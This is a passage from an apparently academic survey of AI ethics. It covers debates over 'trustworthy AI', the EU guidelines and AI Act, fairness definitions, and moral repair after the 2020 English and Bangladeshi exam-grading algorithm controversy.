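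Ryan's disagreement with the expert group is also fairly narrow, because Ryan doesn't object to trusting people or companies. The group had conceded that people don't usually call machines trustworthy, and it listed the designers, their organisations and the wider sociotechnical system alongside the technology as possible objects of trust. By Ryan's account, eBay users rely on the auction site's algorithms and trust the company. A patient could likewise rely on the tumour program and trust the hospital.

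### Replies, and the case of the missed tumour

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject the first premise because it ties trustworthiness too closely to human psychology. A self-driving car, for example, can be trustworthy or untrustworthy even though it has no goodwill. On their definition, something is trustworthy with regard to a task to the degree that it is disposed to fulfil its obligations to perform that task. Calling it trustworthy without qualification means that it comes close enough to the maximum degree by the standards of the conversation. Those standards depend partly on who is speaking, so patients and hospital managers could judge the same program differently and both be right.

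A machine makes no promises, so Simion and Kelp derive its obligations from its function. A heart, for example, is supposed to pump blood because earlier hearts did so and kept their owners alive. If it stops pumping, it is malfunctioning, even though it never promised anything. Simion and Kelp reject the idea that the obligations come from the designer's plan, using an example much like the hospital one. If the plan for a cancer-diagnosis program leaves out the most common kind of tumour, the program works exactly as designed but is clearly less trustworthy than one that finds those tumours.

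They also think their account repairs a weakness in lists such as the expert group's. A list can name the right properties without explaining why they belong together, or why explainability should be on it and something else not. If a system's function determines which properties belong on its list, a tumour program and a warehouse robot can have different lists for the same reason.

But a function can be bad. Suppose an insurer uses a program whose function is to find pretexts for refusing claims. Even if the program fulfils this function very well, no customer would call it trustworthy. Simion and Kelp say only that trustworthy AI often has properties such as justice, which leaves some room for cases like this one. They could also answer that other obligations override the function, but those obligations would then need a source other than the function. Metzinger's worry about good technology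 in the wrong hands still seems to apply.

*Keep Trusting* defends the concept in another way. It grants that trust between people is special and proposes a separate notion of trust for AI, which shares a conceptual core with the ordinary one. This notion is meant to capture the ethical choices made in designing and using a system, which talk of reliability tends to miss.

The tumour program shows why this could matter. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a tumour. On one setting, the program finds 9 of the tumours and flags 90 healthy patients. On a stricter setting, it finds 7 and flags 20 healthy patients. The stricter setting makes 23 errors instead of 91, but it misses two more tumours. The number of errors isn't enough to determine which setting is better, because someone has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more tumour. A doctor who uses the program accepts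 that decision, often without knowing that anyone made it. Ryan could accept this and say that the people who chose the setting are the ones to trust or distrust.

Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* that trying to build morally trustworthy AI is unethical, because it encourages trust in something that can't be trustworthy, and unnecessary. They argue that users need calibration, which means relying on a system as much as its performance warrants, and that telling users how reliable the system is would be enough to achieve this. The tumour program might report that it is right on 95 percent of clear scans but only 70 percent of blurred ones, and a doctor could then examine the blurred ones herself.

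This is the most practical of the proposals, and a hospital could adopt it without settling what trust is. But somebody has to produce the percentages, perhaps by testing the program on patients who differ from the hospital's own. The doctor has to trust the testers, and the patient, who sees neither the scan nor the figures, has to trust the doctor. Better information about the program reduces the need to trust it, but people still depend on each other much as before.

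If the program missed a tumour, Ryan would look for the fault in the hospital or the developer. Simion and Kelp could add that the program fell short of its own obligations, but the patient would still have to seek compensation from people. All of these philosophers could agree that the hospital should have tested the program and that someone should answer for the mistake. So the dispute affects what people call such a program more than how they run it.

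The name could still do harm if doctors check a program less carefully because it is labelled "trustworthy". Whether they do is an empirical question that conceptual analysis won't settle. Metzinger later softened his criticism somewhat. In 2020 he and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology and fellow member of the group, reviewed the Commission's next policy paper on AI. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they repeated that calling a technology trustworthy raises fundamental conceptual problems, but called the emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

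### Whether one standard can fit all AI

The philosopher Vincenzo Politi raised a different doubt about the guidelines in *One, none, one hundred thousand AIs* (2022), his review of the volume that contains the Stony Road chapter. He noticed that two of the volume's other chapters give advice that is hard to combine.

Federico Cabitza discusses AI that helps doctors make decisions. He fears that a program that gives good explanations may make doctors overconfident or lazy, and suggests building in some friction, for instance by having the program offer several answers so that the doctor has to choose. Francesco Amigoni and Viola Schiaffonati discuss autonomous robots such as self-driving cars. They recommend testing them in realistic conditions, with bad weather and pedestrians who break the rules, because a robot that behaves well in a laboratory may not do so on a road.

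Cabitza's advice doesn't transfer to cars, because a car that stopped to offer its passenger several answers would no longer be autonomous. Politi also finds it hard to see how anyone could test medical decision aids the way engineers test vehicles. He concludes that "AI" covers things too different for one set of rules, and that guidelines for AI in general risk becoming empty. He would start from particular cases and work towards tentative general norms.

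Politi is probably too pessimistic about testing. A hospital could run the tumour program for a year without showing doctors its results, then compare its findings with theirs. But the hospital would learn little about how seeing the results affects doctors' behaviour, which is what Cabitza worries about.

The wider point is hard to dispute, but it counts against the guidelines only if they have to apply in the same way everywhere. "Human oversight" could mean a second reading of every scan in a hospital and an emergency stop in a factory. A hospital can use such a general requirement to identify what to consider, but people who know hospitals still have to work out what it demands. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly treats trust as distinct from trustworthiness and dependent on context, and recommends frameworks for particular sectors. Researchers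 have done little of this work. According to *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of articles from two leading conferences on AI ethics, few studies deal adequately with how a system's technical abilities interact with the social setting in which people use it.

### Ethics washing and the AI Act

Metzinger's other charge was political. According to Times Higher Education, he told university leaders in April 2019 that companies had created an "industry" of ethics washing, cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. His tasks in the expert group had included drafting "red lines", uses of AI that should be off limits, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The published guidelines contain only "critical concerns" and no red lines. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not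 adopt, wrote the day after publication that he shared Metzinger's disappointment and endorsed the charge (Häggström 2019).

Metzinger called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, but also a compromise he was not proud of. A year later, he and Coeckelbergh looked back in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, whose introduction raised the possibility that the group's ethicists had been a fig leaf. But in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger called the basic European idea exactly right. He thought Europe would often lose to Silicon Valley and China on technology but might compete by offering AI that people had ethical reasons to trust. This economic argument for ethics resembles the Commission's earlier hopes for big data.

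Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, saw the guidelines as a step towards law. The subtitle of her paper *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes a "continuous journey" towards an appropriate framework for governing AI.

Events have mostly supported Smuha. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines, and the Act became law in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, places detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and leaves most other systems alone or requires only some transparency. Its preamble cites the guidelines and their seven requirements. Several of these, including human oversight, data governance, transparency, accuracy and robustness, became binding duties for high-risk systems. The Act leaves environmental well-being largely to voluntary codes. It bans some forms of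 social scoring, so one of Metzinger's red lines did become law. It doesn't restrict autonomous weapons, because it excludes military uses.

So the guidelines did not replace regulation. They may have delayed it, as Metzinger feared, but it is hard to tell how soon the Commission would have proposed a law without them. They may even have saved time by giving the Commission a list of requirements to work from.

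A clearer delay came later, from an amendment to the Act called the Digital Omnibus. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect six days earlier and, as the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is for AI in products already covered by European safety law, which would normally include the tumour program. The Commission had argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Critics of industry influence may see the postponement as what Metzinger warned about, but it did not require an ethics debate.

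Simon now has a part in enforcement through the scientific panel she joined in June 2026. The panel advises on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and can warn the Commission about risks from them. This work does not cover programs that only read scans.

The Act has also revived the conceptual dispute. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study the regulation of technology at Oxford, objected that the draft law treated AI as trustworthy once its risks were acceptable. A regulator might accept that a program misses one tumour in ten because doctors working alone miss more. A patient could agree and still have no reason to trust the hospital using it, which may use the program carelessly or hide its mistakes. Whether the hospital deserves trust depends partly on what it does for patients whose tumours the program misses, and the guidelines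 contain little more than a sentence on redress for them.

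## Preventing algorithmic harm and repairing it afterwards

Rieder has written with Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher now at Hong Kong Baptist University, about preventing algorithmic harm and about what victims deserve when prevention fails. The 2020 article on Value Sensitive Design, which they wrote with Simon, dealt with prevention. In 2025 they wrote about redress, on which the expert group's guidelines had offered little.

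### Designing for values

Value Sensitive Design is a method for identifying human values and building them into a technology during its design. Batya Friedman and other researchers developed it from the mid-1990s. Simon and colleagues describe three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more. For a program that sets exam grades, the conceptual investigation would involve working out what fairness means for grades, which other values matter, and whom the program affects. Those affected include people who never use it, such as next year's applicants for the same university places. In the empirical investigation, the designers use interviews, surveys and observation to learn what these people care about and whether they act as they say they do. In the technical investigation, the designers examine which values an existing program helps or hinders, or build in features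 that support the chosen values, such as a way to appeal.

The article also revives a classification of bias that Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published in 1996. Preexisting bias comes from the prejudices of designers or society, and often enters a system without anyone noticing. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, or from forcing something qualitative into numbers. Emergent bias appears once a system is in use, when values change or the users differ from those the designers had in mind. Simon and colleagues think research on fairness in machine learning has concentrated on preexisting bias, especially in training data, and neglected the other two.

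They also warn that fairness has no agreed definition. Researchers had proposed more than twenty definitions within a few years, and some of them contradict each other. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that helps US judges estimate whether defendants will reoffend, gave false alarms more often for black defendants than for white ones. The company behind it replied that its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

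Both could be right. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, the program flags 80 percent of those who will reoffend, and 80 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. It then wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend, or 20 percent, but only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5 percent. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, a program that gives any false alarms can't make all three percentages equal across the groups.

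Value Sensitive Design would require the designers to state which of these percentages they want to equalise, and to consult defendants as well as judges. It has no rule for deciding whose view should prevail when they disagree, and Simon and colleagues don't offer one.

They conclude that better tools won't be enough. Programs can expose and correct flaws in human judgement, but people tend to trust them too readily. They also think society has to remedy the inequalities that produce biased data, and that some decisions shouldn't be left to algorithms at all. This is sensible, though they don't say how to recognise those decisions.

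### The argument of "After Harm"

In *After Harm*, Wong and Rieder (2025) note that ethics guidelines and the AI Act deal mostly with prevention, which can't be complete. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that accidents are normal in complex, tightly coupled systems, where parts interact in unforeseen ways and problems spread before anyone can step in. Wong and Rieder think modern algorithmic systems fit this description. They add that some harm isn't accidental, because an organisation accepts it as a by-product or somebody intends it.

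The usual responses to algorithmic harm are to withdraw the system, reverse its decisions and pay compensation. Withdrawal protects people in the future but doesn't help those already harmed. Reversal and compensation are meant to restore what victims lost, but Wong and Rieder argue that a serious wrong also damages a victim's moral standing and relationships, and that this damage can outlast the loss.

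So they call for moral repair, which the philosopher Margaret Walker describes as restoring trust, hope and shared standards after a wrong. Without it, victims may suffer a "second injury", Walker's term for being ignored, and the public may lose trust in both the authorities and the system. Wong and Rieder's conference abstract *When Algorithms Fail* (2025) gives a shorter version of the argument. In both texts the main evidence comes from one case.

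### The exam grades of 2020

In March 2020, the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of Covid-19. They included A levels, which decide most university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had advised holding the exams with social distancing. Williamson instead directed it to have grades calculated and to keep results from rising much above the previous year's.

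According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), teachers predicted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. A model then predicted the spread of grades for each school and subject from the school's past results, adjusted for how well its current students had done in earlier exams. If it predicted two As and nothing higher for a class of 20, the student ranked third could get no more than a B.

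Ofqual did not simply use the teachers' grades because they would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent. Its chair, Roger Taylor, explained the problem at a hearing published as the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020). If 1,000 students each have an 80 percent chance of an A, all of them can reasonably consider themselves A-grade students, but in a normal year about 200 would miss that grade in the exam. The model had to identify those 200 without exam results.

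According to Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020), 39.1 percent of A-level grades in England were lower than teachers had predicted: 35.6 percent by one grade, 3.3 percent by two and 0.2 percent by three. Students protested, and on 17 August, four days after the results came out, Taylor announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020) that everyone would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one.

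*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, argues that it is reasonable to correct for a school whose teachers habitually predict grades that are too high, but that it was unfair to tie students' grades so closely to their school's past record, because a grade is supposed to reflect individual achievement.

The model also had a technical bias. It couldn't reliably predict results for very small classes, so it gave more weight to their teachers' generous predictions, which particularly helped private schools. Taylor maintained that private schools would have gained even more from the teachers' grades alone.

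Ofqual tried to prevent harm by testing about a dozen models, checking the results for bias against particular groups, and holding a consultation in which 89 percent of respondents supported the aims of its statistical approach. It knew that bright students at historically weak schools could lose out, and relied on appeals to correct this. In its written statement to Parliament, Ofqual (2020) said the approach had lost public confidence even where it worked exactly as intended.

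The case therefore supports Wong and Rieder's claim that precautions can fail. Perrow's explanation doesn't apply, because no complex system had gone out of control. Wong and Rieder's remark about accepted by-products fits the case better. Ofqual also concluded that a better algorithm wouldn't have made the results much more acceptable, so awarding grades is a good candidate for the kind of decision that Simon and colleagues would keep away from algorithms.

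### What remained in Bangladesh

Students in more than 160 countries, including many in Bangladesh, take A levels through British exam boards. For *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, starting almost a year after the results came out. They call the effects that persist after an algorithm has been withdrawn the "algorithmic imprint".

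They attribute the grades to Ofqual's algorithm, and Wong and Rieder follow them. But most of the students were candidates of one exam board, Cambridge International, whose *Explanation of awarding grades for June 2020 series* (2020) describes a four-step process that the board developed itself. Like Ofqual's, it combined teachers' grades, rankings and schools' past results. The difference in who developed the process matters for moral repair because it affects who owed these students an apology.

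The process suited Bangladesh badly, which is a clear example of emergent bias. Many students there leave serious study to the last month or two, so their earlier work is a poor guide to how they would have done in the exams. Teachers mark practice exams harshly to motivate students, and many teachers assumed that the algorithm would raise the marks to compensate. Cambridge International (2020) reported that just over half its grades worldwide matched the teachers' predictions and that most of the others were lower.

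Students could not reach the boards, so they blamed their teachers. One teacher had 83 missed calls in two hours. After the boards reversed the grades, many students apologised to their teachers, but the teachers stayed angry with the boards. All 33 students ended up with the same grades as before or better ones, but most still spoke of a "bad aftertaste" and a sense of injustice.

The reversal also did not fully remove the algorithm's influence. The boards had required teachers to rank students without ties because the algorithm needed such a ranking. The revised results used the grades these teachers gave, and every teacher who was asked said they would have graded differently without the ranking.

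Wong and Rieder leave out this finding, although it is the most concrete one in the study. It also doesn't quite support their argument, since regrading could have removed the distortion. Their claim that even a complete reversal would fall short depends on what people said about their feelings and relationships, which is believable but soft evidence. In the second round of interviews, the researchers introduced the idea of the imprint and encouraged people to reflect on events in those terms, which may have strengthened the sense of lasting injury. And students whose exams were cancelled because of a pandemic would probably have been unhappy under any system.

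### Walker's six tasks

Walker divides moral repair into six tasks. Applied to the exam grades, they come to roughly this:

1. **Placing responsibility:** establish what the minister, the regulator and the exam boards each decided.
2. **Acknowledging the harm:** correct the grades, and also apologise to students and to the teachers who took the blame.
3. **Reaffirming standards:** state publicly that a grade should reflect a student's own work.
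4. **Restoring trust:** show that future grading will respect that standard.
5. **Sustaining hope:** give people who no longer trust the exam authorities some reason to think they could deserve trust again.
6. **Reconnecting the parties:** have the boards and the regulator talk directly with students and teachers, as far as both sides are willing.

Wong and Rieder recommend accepting responsibility, apologising publicly and promising that nothing similar will happen again. They don't mention that much of this had already happened in England. Ofqual said it was "extremely sorry" when it reversed the grades, and Williamson (2020) apologised for the distress in his *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*. Whittaker (2021) reported in *Teacher assessment grades to replace GCSE and A-level exams in 2021* that Williamson promised to trust teachers rather than algorithms when the government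 cancelled exams again in January 2021. The recommendation fits Bangladesh better. Cambridge International thanked schools for their patience in its notice of 17 August 2020, but neither that notice nor its longer update three days later contained an apology.

A little evidence suggests that the English apologies helped. Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2023) report in *The algorithm will screw you* that, in their earlier study of tweets about the affair, sentiment improved after the reversal, fell when the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm", and improved again when Taylor apologised in Parliament. This is weak support, because the software scores the words people use and "mutant" is itself a negative word.

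### Who apologises when responsibility is unclear

Moral repair begins with finding those responsible, so it faces the responsibility gap that Rieder and Simon had raised in their paper on the new empiricism. Wong and Rieder tentatively propose communal responsibility as an answer. When no individual is clearly responsible, or those responsible refuse to act, the community should recognise the victims, give them some relief and reaffirm the broken standards.

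The exam case doesn't test this answer well, because there was hardly a gap. It does show that people can spread blame until it is hard to locate, even when they know who decided what. Taylor told the committee that the minister had chosen calculated grades and that Ofqual had designed the algorithm, but Ofqual's written statement concluded that "the blame lies with us collectively". The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, summed up the statement as "Not me, guv", though Taylor replied that Ofqual fully accepted its share.

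In principle, communal responsibility doesn't excuse those responsible for the harm. It gives the community work to do without blaming it, and Wong and Rieder still put identifying the responsible parties first. In practice, it could reward concealment, since a company that kept poor records might leave the repair to the public. A sensible safeguard would be to presume that whoever chose to use the system is responsible for repair unless they can show otherwise.

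A community also can't sincerely apologise for something it didn't do. It can acknowledge the harm, investigate and pay for help, which may be worth more than an apology. Wong and Rieder don't say which community they mean. A parliamentary committee could question Ofqual in public, but students in Bangladesh had no representatives on it, and their own community had little power over exam boards in Britain.

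### Apologies, legal remedies and other cases

Wong and Rieder want organisations to apologise as well as reverse decisions and compensate victims. The danger is that organisations will only apologise, because that costs the least. A student who had lost a university place in August 2020 needed the right grade before the place went to somebody else, and an apology alone would have been close to an insult. Legal remedies should therefore come first, and an apology shouldn't reduce what a victim can claim.

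Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, give some idea of what usually happens. They studied 1,060 incidents from a public repository of harms involving AI and algorithms:

| What followed | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Acknowledgement, such as public statements or protest | 54% |
| Attribution, through investigations or lawsuits | 47% |
| Remedy, meaning punishment or compensation | 15% |
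| Reform, such as redesign, withdrawal or new rules | 28% |

The most common response, in 541 incidents, was a public statement by whoever had caused the harm, but this count includes denials and excuses as well as apologies. Compensation followed in only 65 incidents, and 47 led to a product or feature being discontinued.

These figures are evidence against Wong and Rieder's assumption that withdrawal, reversal and compensation are the prevailing responses to algorithmic harm. Wong and Rieder ask what else victims need, but for most victims in the repository, the more urgent problem seems to be that they got no compensation.

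The counts are approximate because the repository relies mostly on news reports, which miss private settlements, and because a language model did most of the classification. The model agreed with human coders on 87 percent of actions in a test sample. Errors matter most for rare outcomes. If the model had wrongly found compensation in 5 percent of the incidents without any, it would have produced about 50 false cases. But statements are so much more common than compensation that the ordering is probably right.

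The exam case was unusual because the authorities knew every student affected and could correct the grades within days. Job applicants may never learn that a program screened them out, nobody can apologise to victims they can't identify, and no one can reverse a wrongful arrest. If resentment lasted even where correction was quick, it probably lasts after worse harms, so the idea of an imprint should apply widely. The exam case could also have helped to show whether moral repair removes the imprint, because English students received public apologies that Cambridge's notices did not offer. But Ehsan and colleagues interviewed people only in Bangladesh.
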